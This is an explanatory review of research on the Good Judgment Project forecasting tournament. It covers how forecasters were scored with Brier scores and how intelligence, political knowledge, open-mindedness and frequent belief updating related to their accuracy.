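# Cognitive and dispositional predictors of forecasting accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

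## How the Good Judgment Project measured forecasting skill

The Good Judgment Project was a research team, led from the University of Pennsylvania, that asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events. It competed in a forecasting tournament funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. The five competing teams each recruited their own forecasters, chose their own methods and sent their probabilities to an independent evaluator every day, according to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project won in all four years.

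The tournament followed a 2011 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which had urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The little evidence that existed looked discouraging. People often cite a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, later one of the project's designers, for the finding that experts can fail to beat random guessing. The study covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. But as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, it promised the experts anonymity and had no public winners or losers, so they had less reason to do their best than the tournament's forecasters did.

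The project's winning tournament entry combined many people's forecasts by formula. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied the individual forecasters. Using the first two seasons, they asked whether some people consistently forecast world politics better than others or whether a good record is luck. They also asked which traits, working conditions and habits were associated with accuracy.

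### The forecasters, the questions and the experiment

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training; their average age was 36. The first season began in September 2011 with 1,593 people who entered probabilities on a website. Another 653 traded in prediction markets, but the 2015 paper excludes them because markets yield no comparable score for an individual. To get stable estimates of ability, Mellers and colleagues kept only the 743 people, fewer than half of the starters, who forecast in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions. Participants received just $150 for the first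 season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, so the findings describe educated people who liked forecasting enough to continue for a second season.

IARPA chose the 199 questions used over the two seasons, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their methods. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Another asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012 (at least 20 people infected and five casualties). Most questions (150) had a yes-or-no answer; the rest offered several outcomes or were conditional. Questions stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of 109, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, but had to answer 25 in a season to qualify for payment. On average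 they tried 121.

The tournament also included an experiment. In the first season, the project randomly assigned people to receive training in probabilistic reasoning, training in scenario building, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see how others were forecasting, or to join a team that discussed the questions online. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the companion paper by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), reports that the training in probabilistic reasoning took about 45 minutes. People learned to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates when they had several, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. In the second season, the project kept only the probability training and the teams, which had worked best, and compared them with no training and working alone.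 Because assignment was random, differences in accuracy between the groups cannot come from keener or cleverer people having signed up for one of them. The project could not randomly assign traits like intelligence, so a link between such a trait and accuracy may have other causes.

After the first season, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues excluded them from the analysis because their second season was very different from everyone else's. Including them did not change the results.

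### The Brier score

A forecast of 75% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. To grade it, the tournament used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950: take the gap between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), square the gaps and add them up. Someone who gave "yes" 75%, and so "no" 25%, and saw "yes" come true scores

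(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

The same forecast would have scored 1.125 if the answer had been "no". Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast with total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Because the score squares each error, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 75% likely. Reporting 75% gives a score of 0.125 if the event happens and 1.125 if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects an average of 0.375. Reporting 100% gives 0 or 2, for an expected average of 0.5, and reporting 50% gives 0.5 either way. In general, someone who believes p and reports q has an expected score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this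 property "strictly proper".

A score on a single question can still mislead badly. On September 1, 2011, the project asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, roughly the historical rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered the figure as quiet weeks went by. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report in the companion paper that trained teams, despite their better method, averaged 1.44 on that question, which was worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

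So the researchers averaged over many questions, and there the freedom to choose questions causes trouble. Someone who answers only easy ones will have a fine average whatever their ability. The remedy is to standardize: on each question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered and divide by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the scores spread around that average. Take an invented question with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Our forecaster with 0.125 gets

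(0.125 − 0.30) / 0.20 = −0.875,

or about −0.88, which is most of a standard deviation better than the field. On a harder question where the field averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.40, a raw score of 0.55 would earn exactly the same −0.875. A person's standardized Brier score is the average of such figures over all the questions he or she answered.

Standardizing scores adjusts for question difficulty, but not for forecasters choosing questions on subjects they know. The tournament encouraged this selection because anyone who skipped a question received their group's average score for it on the leaderboard, so answering helped only when a forecaster expected to beat that average. The researchers excluded these filled-in scores from the 2015 analysis; including them would only have reduced the differences between forecasters. Standardizing also does not account for when a forecast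 was made or how often the forecaster revised it.

### Correlation, variance explained and reliability

Most of the findings about forecasters are correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation between a test and the score means that people who did better on the test tended to forecast more accurately. Among the 743 forecasters, the standardized scores had a standard deviation of 0.29. If a test correlated −0.5 with those scores, a person one standard deviation above average on the test would be expected to have a standardized score about 0.15 (half of 0.29) below average.

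Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, four forecasters with Brier scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.02. Suppose the forecaster who scored 0.1 and one of those who scored 0.3 passed a test, and the other two failed it. Guessing each person's score from their group's average (0.2 for those who passed, 0.4 for those who failed) is off by 0.1 every time, which leaves a variance of 0.01. The test has explained half of the variance, and the correlation between passing it and Brier score is −0.71, whose square is 0.5. A correlation of −0.2 explains 4% of the variance.

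A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 76 a minute later is not very reliable. For a test with many items, psychologists usually report Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 as people who do well on some items also do well on the others. An alpha of 0.88 means, roughly, that 88% of the variance in total scores comes from differences between people that recur across items, and 12% comes from noise. Noise in either of two measures moves the observed correlation between them closer to zero. If a trait's true correlation with accuracy were −0.5, but the test of the trait had a reliability of 0.50 and the accuracy score had a reliability of 0.88, researchers would observe a correlation of about −0.33.

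### Skill or luck

There are serious arguments that success in political forecasting is luck. Tetlock himself set them out in a chapter of his 2005 book, and *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) excerpts that chapter at length. Small causes can have huge effects. In a textbook model of an animal population, changing one parameter from 3.94 to 3.935 makes almost no difference for about twenty-five years, after which the population follows a different path. Opponents with much at stake second-guess each other until the outcome resembles a random walk. People also see patterns where there are none. In a classroom demonstration that Tetlock watched at Yale, food appeared at random on the left side of a maze 60% of the time. A rat settled on the left and was right about 60% of the time, while the students looked for a rule and were right 52% of the time. Mellers and colleagues (2023)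 add that history can't be repeated, so nobody can observe a thousand Syrian civil wars and count how they end.

If luck determined forecasting accuracy, some forecasters would still finish with excellent records, just as some people who toss a coin ten times get nine heads. But those records would not help predict their accuracy on the next set of questions. The luck hypothesis is therefore testable, because it implies little or no consistency in a person's accuracy from one question to another.

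The forecasters in the 2015 paper did better than chance. Their average raw Brier score was 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers every time. (The second figure is above 0.5 because some questions had more than two answers.) They were also on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% expected by chance. These results show that the forecasters knew something, but they are weak evidence of special skill, because anyone who understood that most governments survive most months could also beat chance.

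To separate skill from luck, Mellers and colleagues measured how consistently people performed across questions. Treating each question as an item in a long exam, they found an alpha of 0.88 for the standardized scores, where pure luck would give a value near zero. They also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried about 15 each, and tracked both groups for the rest of the tournament. A gap due to luck would have closed almost at once, but the gap between these groups averaged 0.54 on the remaining questions, over nearly two years. The paper describes this as more than half a standard deviation, which is correct for scores on a single question but understates the difference. People's averages vary much less than their scores on any one question, and 0.54 is nearly twice the standard deviation of those averages. If the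 averages followed a bell curve, even perfectly identifying the top and bottom hundred would have given a gap of only about 0.9.

The same people also tended to do well across different regions, longer and shorter questions, and different answer formats, and in each case a single underlying factor accounted for much of the pattern. In later work on the project's data, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) cite a correlation of 0.75 between people's accuracy on two random sets of questions, but only 0.37 and 0.44 between their leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons.

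The elite teams are better-known evidence of forecasting skill, but weaker evidence than the comparison of the best and worst hundred forecasters. Before the teams' first season, some experts told the project to expect nothing from them, because the "supers" had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average. Tetlock and colleagues report that they did not fall back at all. But each super had also gained eleven very good teammates and a flattering title, either of which might have hidden a decline. That comparison avoids this problem because it excludes the elite teams.

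These results rule out the strong form of the luck hypothesis, at least for questions of this kind. None of the questions stayed open much longer than a year, and a system that becomes unpredictable after twenty-five years may be fairly predictable over the next hundred days. The skeptics are still mostly right about single questions, where luck dominates. Over 100 to 200 questions, an alpha of 0.88 requires an average correlation of only about 0.04 to 0.07 between any two of them, so a person's score on one question is almost useless for predicting their score on another. Consistent differences between people appear only when scores from many questions are combined.

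Steady differences between forecasters can also come from something other than talent. Being on a good team helped a forecaster on every question of the season, and so did habitually waiting for more news before answering. Both would raise the alpha, just as greater talent would.

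## Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness

Mellers and colleagues predicted that more intelligent, better informed and more open-minded people would forecast more accurately. All three traits correlated with accuracy as predicted, but only modestly for intelligence and knowledge and very weakly for open-mindedness.

### Intelligence

The researchers expected inductive reasoning, cognitive reflection and numeracy to help forecasters. Judging whether an African leader will fall from power takes inductive reasoning, because a forecaster has to find comparable cases in history and work out what they have in common. Cognitive reflection, the habit of distrusting the first answer that comes to mind, also helps. Numeracy is needed for other questions, such as whether Brent crude oil will pass $115 a barrel by a certain date. A forecaster should check how close the price already is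 and how often it moves that far in the time left.

The project measured inductive reasoning with a 12-item version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Two short tests of cognitive reflection contained questions with tempting wrong answers. In one question, people had to say whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It doesn't, because things other than flowers could also have petals, but it is easy to say yes because the conclusion is true. Three short mathematical problems measured numeracy.

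Raven's scores correlated at −0.23 with the standardized Brier score, the two reflection tests at −0.15 and −0.14, and numeracy at −0.09. Combining the tests into one measure of fluid intelligence gave a correlation of −0.22, no stronger than for the Raven's test alone. If intelligence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of this size means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen forecasters will be the more accurate one about 57% of the time.

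The numeracy figure is hard to interpret because the problems were too easy. Between 86% and 93% of people solved each one, and the test's reliability was only 0.11. The volunteers were also an able group. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the Raven's test, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the older reflection test, they averaged 2.10 out of 3, close to MIT students' 2.18. Correlations tend to be smaller in such a group than among people with a wider spread of ability.

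The Raven's score may partly reflect patience as well as reasoning, and patience would also help with forecasting. People who spent longer on the test were slightly better forecasters (−0.12).

### Does practice make up for ability?

Psychologists disagree about how much intelligence matters for expertise. Some argue that top performers, such as chess grandmasters, have exceptional cognitive abilities. Others, notably Anders Ericsson, argue that above a moderately high threshold of intelligence, expertise depends on long, deliberate practice. Mellers and colleagues reasoned that the tournament could test these views. The correlation between intelligence and accuracy should hold steady through the tournament if superior intelligence is necessary for expertise, but shrink as forecasters gain experience if practice can make up for lower intelligence.

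The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.01). Comparing the first and last 30 or 40 questions gave similar results.

This fits the practice theory, but there are other explanations. The last 50 questions were different from the first 50, and reasoning ability may have mattered less for them. Also, after the first season, the project reassigned the people who had worked alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, and put some of them into teams. Teammates shared news and arguments, so a weaker reasoner could rely on a stronger one without having learned much.

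Later scores may also have been noisier, perhaps because some people answered fewer questions as the tournament went on, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole decline. A correlation is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability, so for noise alone to weaken it from −0.22 to −0.10, the later scores would have to be only about a fifth as reliable as the early ones.

A stronger test would be to give the same questions to new and experienced forecasters at the same time and check whether Raven's scores mattered less among the experienced ones. Mellers and colleagues cautioned that two years of forecasting is far short of the 10,000 hours that Ericsson associates with expertise, and they applied the idea that practice reduces the advantage of intelligence only to people of above-average ability.

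### Political knowledge

Intelligence is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know how institutions work. One early question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. Most members were in favor, but the permanent members of the Security Council had many ways to delay a vote. A forecaster who knew only about the majority support might have expected quick recognition.

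The project measured political knowledge with two true-or-false quizzes, one with 35 items before the first season and one with 50 before the second. People judged, for example, whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute, or whether the Gini coefficient measures the rate of economic expansion (it measures inequality). Quiz scores correlated with the standardized Brier score at −0.18 for the first quiz, −0.20 for the second and −0.22 for the two combined. The paper's table of correlations gives 0.59 as the correlation between the two quizzes, but one sentence in the text mistakenly presents it as the correlation between knowledge and accuracy.

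Knowledge was therefore about as good a predictor as intelligence, and the two were largely separate, with correlations between the quizzes and the intelligence tests all between 0.01 and 0.12. Intelligence and knowledge each still had a significant effect (−0.18 and −0.15) in a regression that also included open-mindedness, training and teamwork. These figures are the changes in the accuracy score, in standard deviations, when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

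It is less clear that knowledge causes accuracy. People who enjoy following world affairs will know more about them and may also work harder at their forecasts. Keen participants had presumably read a lot of news during the full season of forecasting before the second quiz, but that can't explain the result for the first quiz, which was nearly as strong.

### Open-mindedness

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to weigh it fairly. The project measured it by asking volunteers to rate seven statements, such as that people should take into account evidence that goes against their beliefs, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). There was good reason to expect it to matter for forecasting, because in earlier laboratory research people with high scores had searched longer for information and made better estimates of uncertain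 quantities.

In the tournament, open-mindedness had a correlation of only −0.10 with the standardized Brier score. This was statistically significant in a sample of 743, but it means that the more open-minded of two forecasters would be the more accurate one only about 53% of the time. The effect was no longer significant in the regression with intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork. Some of the original correlation may have come from the other traits, since open-minded people also did better on the longer reflection test (0.22) and the knowledge quizzes (0.12 and 0.13). Mellers and colleagues then fitted a structural model, which estimates several regressions together and treats intelligence and knowledge as hidden quantities behind the test scores. In that model, open-mindedness had a small but significant effect of −0.07 (confidence interval −0.13 to −0.01), compared with −0.24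 for intelligence and −0.16 for knowledge. The evidence for this effect is weak because it was significant in one reasonable model but not in the other.

Nearly everyone claimed to be open-minded, which makes it hard to tell people apart on this measure. The average answer was 5.91 out of 7, and nobody averaged below 4.

The project also measured need for closure, the desire to reach a conclusion quickly and avoid ambiguity. People with a greater need for closure should forecast less accurately, but the trait's correlation with the Brier score was just 0.03.

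### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known claim about thinking style and forecasting comes from Tetlock's 2005 study of experts. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes Tetlock's description of hedgehogs as confident people who extend one big idea into new areas and are impatient with those who "do not get it". Foxes distrust grand schemes, piece together information from many sources and doubt their own forecasts. The foxes among his experts were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Atanasov and Himmelstein report the correlation as 0.30 in their text and 0.35 in their table.

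The Good Judgment Project asked its volunteers whether they were more like a fox or a hedgehog. Hedgehogs had slightly worse Brier scores, but Mellers and colleagues treated the correlation of 0.09 as not significant. They did count the correlation of −0.10 for open-mindedness as a finding, though it is almost the same size. In a sample of 743, any correlation larger than about 0.07 is significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.09 should have been significant too, unless many people skipped the question. It would be more accurate to call both relationships real but tiny, or to call both doubtful. Atanasov and Himmelstein later reanalyzed four seasons of the project's data from people who had forecast alone, and found a correlation of 0.08 for a ten-item fox-hedgehog scale.

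The much stronger relationship that Tetlock found in 2005 was with calibration, which is only one part of accuracy. The other part is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that most of the project's forecasters were fairly well calibrated and that the best ones stood out mainly in discrimination. A thinking style that protects against overconfidence would therefore have made less difference among the project's forecasters than among Tetlock's experts.

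The ten-item scale also had a low reliability of 0.31. Correcting for that would raise the correlation only from 0.08 to about 0.14, so low reliability can't explain the whole gap.

Another reason, suggested by Atanasov and Himmelstein, is that once a trait becomes well known, people learn which answer makes them look good. The 2015 paper gives little sign of this, since it describes the average volunteer as slightly closer to a hedgehog. That average is hard to trust, because the paper describes a single question with answers from 1 to 5 but its table shows scores as high as 6.

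The idea has persisted even though the evidence for it has not held up. The project never used foxiness to select its superforecasters, but David Epstein's popular book *Range* (2019) credited it with identifying a small group of the "foxiest forecasters".

### Self-report and written reasoning

All these measures of thinking style are self-reports, whereas the intelligence and knowledge tests have right answers. Other self-reports predicted accuracy no better in the reanalysis. People's ratings of their own expertise were extremely consistent across question sets (0.97) but did not correlate with accuracy (0.00). The conscientiousness questionnaire was also reliable, but people who described themselves as conscientious were slightly worse forecasters (0.13). Making questionnaires more reliable may therefore not be enough to make them predict accuracy.

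Forecasters' written explanations give a more direct view of how they think. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used computerized text analysis to study these explanations and measured accuracy by how far a forecast beat the crowd's consensus at the time. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review gives the correlations from two studies, with negative values indicating greater accuracy. People tended to be more accurate if they more often referred to comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events (−0.18 and −0.32), weighed opposing arguments (−0.20 and −0.28), or developed a single line of argument in more detail (−0.11 and −0.23). People who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate (0.09 and 0.21).

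Most of these correlations are larger than those for the open-mindedness questionnaire, which suggests that considering both sides helps and that the questionnaire is a poor way to find people who do it. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different people and a different measure of accuracy. People who wrote more were also more accurate (−0.12 and −0.22), so some of the pattern may come from effort. The use of comparison classes is also partly learned, since the project taught it in its training. The project later asked trained forecasters to tag which lessons they had used in each explanation, and Kokotajlo reports that comparison classes were the only lesson with a significant link to better forecasts.

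### The same traits in a later tournament

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein and colleagues (2021) studied new forecasters from two seasons of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions and 326 unpaid volunteers. The second, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 people whom the researchers recruited and paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 11% of the paid group had a bachelor's degree, which the Good Judgment Project had required of every volunteer.

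The table compares the results with those of the 2015 paper and the reanalysis. Himmelstein and colleagues gave more accurate forecasts higher scores, so the table reverses their signs to match the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Trait | Mellers and colleagues | Atanasov and Himmelstein, reanalysis | Hybrid competition, volunteers | Hybrid competition, paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, combined | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.20 | – |
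| Matrix puzzles | −0.23 | – | −0.15 | – |
| Number series | – | – | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.15, −0.14 | – | −0.20 | – |
| Numeracy | −0.09 | – | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Political knowledge | −0.18, −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Intelligence was the most consistent predictor of accuracy. Numeracy became a much better predictor once researchers used a harder test, the Berlin Numeracy scale, which had a reliability of 0.70 among the volunteers and 0.66 among the paid workers. The highest correlations came from the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and so differed less in how much they took part. This makes it less likely that test scores predict accuracy only because motivated people do better on both the tests and the forecasts. But some paid workers may have clicked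 through both without much thought, which would inflate the correlation.

Political knowledge predicted accuracy again, but only about half as well as in the 2015 paper. This was partly because the quizzes were unreliable, with a reliability of 0.44 in the first season and zero in the second, when the researchers cut the quiz to 15 items. But the reanalysis of the Good Judgment Project also found only −0.10, even though its combined quizzes had a reliability of 0.75, so the 2015 figures may be too high. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people also stated how confident they were in each quiz answer. Those who were overconfident made worse forecasts (0.15 and 0.14), and overconfidence predicted accuracy at least as well as political knowledge did.

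Education did not consistently predict forecasting accuracy. More educated volunteers forecast better (−0.13), but more educated paid workers did not, and an advanced degree made no difference in the reanalysis.

Of the three main traits, open-mindedness predicted accuracy least consistently. Among the volunteers it predicted accuracy somewhat better than in 2015, and its correlation reached −0.20 when Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for how early people had made their forecasts. Among the paid workers it had no relationship with accuracy, but the questionnaire's reliability in that group was only 0.24, so the result may reflect the questionnaire more than open-mindedness itself.

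### Superforecasters

If intelligence is only modestly related to accuracy, the very best forecasters need not be exceptionally intelligent. Suppose that Raven's scores and accuracy follow bell curves, with the correlation of −0.23 from the 2015 paper. As a rough estimate, the most accurate 2% would then score about 1.4 points above the average forecaster on the 12-item test, and more than a quarter of them would score below that average.

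The project's own paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), offers four explanations for the superforecasters' success: cognitive abilities and thinking styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and the stimulating environment of the elite teams. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

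Tetlock's popular book describes the typical superforecaster as intelligent, comfortable with numbers, reflective and actively open-minded. Kokotajlo, who summarizes the book, found it hard to tell how much of this description comes from data and how much from Tetlock's interviews. Tetlock also writes that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, is the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster, roughly three times as powerful as intelligence. Kokotajlo could not find the data behind that comparison or a definition of perpetual beta precise enough to measure.

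## Belief updating, deliberation time and effort

How often people revised their forecasts was the best single predictor of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, according to the 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues. They expected people who put more work into the tournament to forecast better, and measured that work by belief updating, deliberation time and the number of questions attempted.

Belief updating was the average number of forecasts a person made per question, including the initial one. Forecasters averaged only 1.58 forecasts per question, although the most active averaged 6.33. Updating correlated at −0.49 with the standardized Brier score, about twice as strongly as the Raven's test did. Of two randomly chosen forecasters, the one who updated more often would be more accurate roughly 66% of the time.

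Deliberation time, meaning how long people viewed a question before entering a forecast, correlated at −0.30. The project recorded it only in the second season, and Mellers and colleagues took logarithms to limit the influence of a few very long visits. They report an average of 3.6, but give the unit as minutes in the text and seconds in a table. If 3.6 is a logarithm, it could mean 37 seconds, 37 minutes or more than an hour, depending on the unit and the base, so it is unclear how long a typical forecaster spent on a question.

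Teamwork explains part of this correlation. People on teams had teammates' comments to read, and they spent longer on questions (0.28) and forecast more accurately (−0.30). Controlling for teamwork reduces the correlation between deliberation time and the score to about −0.24. Deliberation time was almost unrelated to performance on the intelligence tests, so it is not just another measure of ability.

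The number of questions people attempted had a correlation of only 0.07 with their scores, which was not significant. This small correlation combines two opposite tendencies. People who tried more questions also updated more often (0.23), and frequent updating went with better scores. But the paper's correlations imply that, among people who updated equally often, those who tried more questions had worse scores (a partial correlation of about 0.22). Atanasov and Himmelstein found a similar correlation of 0.25 in their reanalysis. Someone who answers every question has less time for each and will sometimes forecast on unfamiliar subjects.

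### Why updating improves a score

Suppose two people both give an event a 70% chance, and it happens. One never returns to the question, while the other moves to 95% for the second half of the time it is open. A 70% forecast scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, and a 95% forecast scores 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The person who stayed at 70% therefore scores 0.18 for the question, while the updater scores the average of the two, 0.0925. Updating only helps if the change is in the right direction. If the event had not happened, the updater would have scored 1.39 and the other person 0.98.

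On many questions, forecasters could easily tell which way to update. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), studied 515 people who had forecast alone during the project's four seasons. They classified 73% of the questions as ones where timing mattered and nothing changed, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. Forecasters could improve their scores on these by lowering the probability of change as the deadline approached. Frequent updaters also did better on the remaining questions, by almost as much, but that result was only marginally significant.

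The advantage of frequent updaters came from their revisions rather than from better initial judgment. When Mellers and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, and when they used only last forecasts, it grew. The other associations stayed strong for first forecasts, so intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork were linked to better initial judgment and not just to more updating.

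Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern. In their regressions, update frequency was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts (0.01) but clearly related to the accuracy of last forecasts (−0.18). Neither analysis of first forecasts adjusted for when people made them. If frequent updaters started earlier, when less was known, these results would understate how good their initial judgment was.

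Updating may also explain some of the consistency in people's accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that scores for people's last forecasts were more consistent across question sets (0.83) than scores for their first forecasts (0.68). They suggest this is because some people reliably put more effort into updating than others.

### How often people update and how far they move

Atanasov and colleagues measured the frequency and size of forecast updates separately, because making many small revisions is very different from making one large one. They also counted confirmations, where a person re-enters the same forecast. In their example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date, confirms the 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%. The update frequency is three, because the initial forecast counts but the confirmation doesn't.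 The average update size is 28 percentage points (the mean of 20 and 36), and one forecast in four is a confirmation.

| Measure | Average | Correlation with standardized Brier score | Consistency across question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 2.0 forecasts per question | −0.32 | 0.98 |
| Update size | 20 percentage points | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Confirmations | 19% of forecasts | 0.03 | 0.83 |

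The frequency correlation is weaker than the −0.49 in the 2015 paper. Atanasov and Himmelstein attribute the gap to different seasons and slightly different rules for selecting forecasters. The selection rules probably mattered, because the 2020 paper included only people who had updated on at least ten questions. This removed people who rarely updated, and the narrower range of update frequency would weaken the correlation. The 2020 paper also left out teams, but that should have made little difference, since being on a team correlated at only 0.11 with updating in the 2015 data.

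People who made large updates had worse scores, mostly because their first forecasts were worse, so they had further to move. Update size was much more strongly related to the accuracy of first forecasts (0.12) than to that of last forecasts (0.04).

Advising people to make smaller updates would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates by up to 30% made scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. Most forecasters, including many who made small updates, changed their forecasts slightly too little.

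A different test is less conclusive. Augenblick and Rabin showed that if someone starts at probability p and updates correctly on evidence, the squared changes in their forecast should add up to p(1 − p) on average, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. For the forecaster who started at 25%, the benchmark is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If Assad stayed in office, the changes of 0.20, 0.36 and 0.09 give 0.178, which is close. People who made small updates exceeded the benchmark by an average of 0.006, compared with 0.074 for those who made large ones. The large updaters may have overreacted to news, but the excess could also come from last forecasts that were far from the outcome.

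Confirming a forecast, which means returning to a question and entering the same number again, takes effort but was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' scores (0.03). People who confirmed often also updated often (a correlation of 0.51), which improved their scores. After Atanasov and colleagues controlled for the frequency and size of updates, people who confirmed more had slightly worse scores.

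Effort and skill seem to be related to different aspects of updating, namely its frequency and the size of each change. Frequent updaters logged in more often, clicked on more news links, and scored higher on political knowledge and open-mindedness, but not on fluid intelligence. Forecasters who made small updates scored higher on fluid intelligence but did not read more news on the site than others.

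There may be a limit to how much frequent updating helps. Superforecasters on the elite teams averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per update. Among these 175 people, smaller updates predicted better scores as strongly as in the main sample, but the effect of frequent updating was about a third weaker and no longer significant.

### Timing and the Brier score

The ordinary Brier score averages a person's errors only from their first forecast onwards, so people can improve their scores just by waiting for more news. This matters for any study of updating. Suppose a third person joins the example above, makes no forecast for the first half of the time the question is open, and then forecasts 95%. This person scores 0.005, far better than the updater's 0.0925.

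Atanasov and colleagues dealt with this by assigning each forecaster the group's average score for the days before their first forecast. It is unclear whether the 2015 paper did the same. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, list it among the studies that did, but Mellers and colleagues describe averaging only the forecasts that people actually made.

Schuler and colleagues argue that even this correction favors latecomers, because the group's average also improves as news comes in. They propose a time-weighted Brier score, which treats a day without a forecast as if the person had spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. It also gives more weight to errors near the end of a question, when forecasting should be easier. In the version they recommend, day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

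time-weighted score = sum of (day number × that day's Brier score) / sum of the day numbers.

On a 100-day question, the last 50 days get about 75% of the weight. The updater now scores 0.049 and the latecomer 0.130, while the person who stayed at 70% still scores 0.18.

Giving more weight to late forecasts is debatable, since people often have to act on early ones. Schuler and colleagues reply that someone who is right early and wrong later was probably just lucky at the start. The weighting made almost no difference to the scores. Time-weighted scores correlated at 0.99 with scores that filled in missing days the same way but weighted every day equally. Both correlated less strongly with the ordinary Brier score (0.63 to 0.69), so the treatment of missing days mattered far more than the weighting.

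Schuler and colleagues tested the new score in simulated tournaments, where they knew each forecaster's true ability. It measured ability more consistently than the ordinary Brier score. But they had assumed that better forecasters start earlier and update more, and the advantage vanished when they removed this assumption. The simulations therefore support the new score only if better forecasters actually behave this way.

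Schuler and colleagues then applied several scoring rules to the project's data, with 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions, and compared the results with 29 other variables. Larger updates were associated with worse scores under every rule, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.28. Training and ordinary teams were associated with slightly better standard Brier scores, but not with better scores under the rules that took timing into account. They suggest that training and team discussions take time and may delay forecasts.

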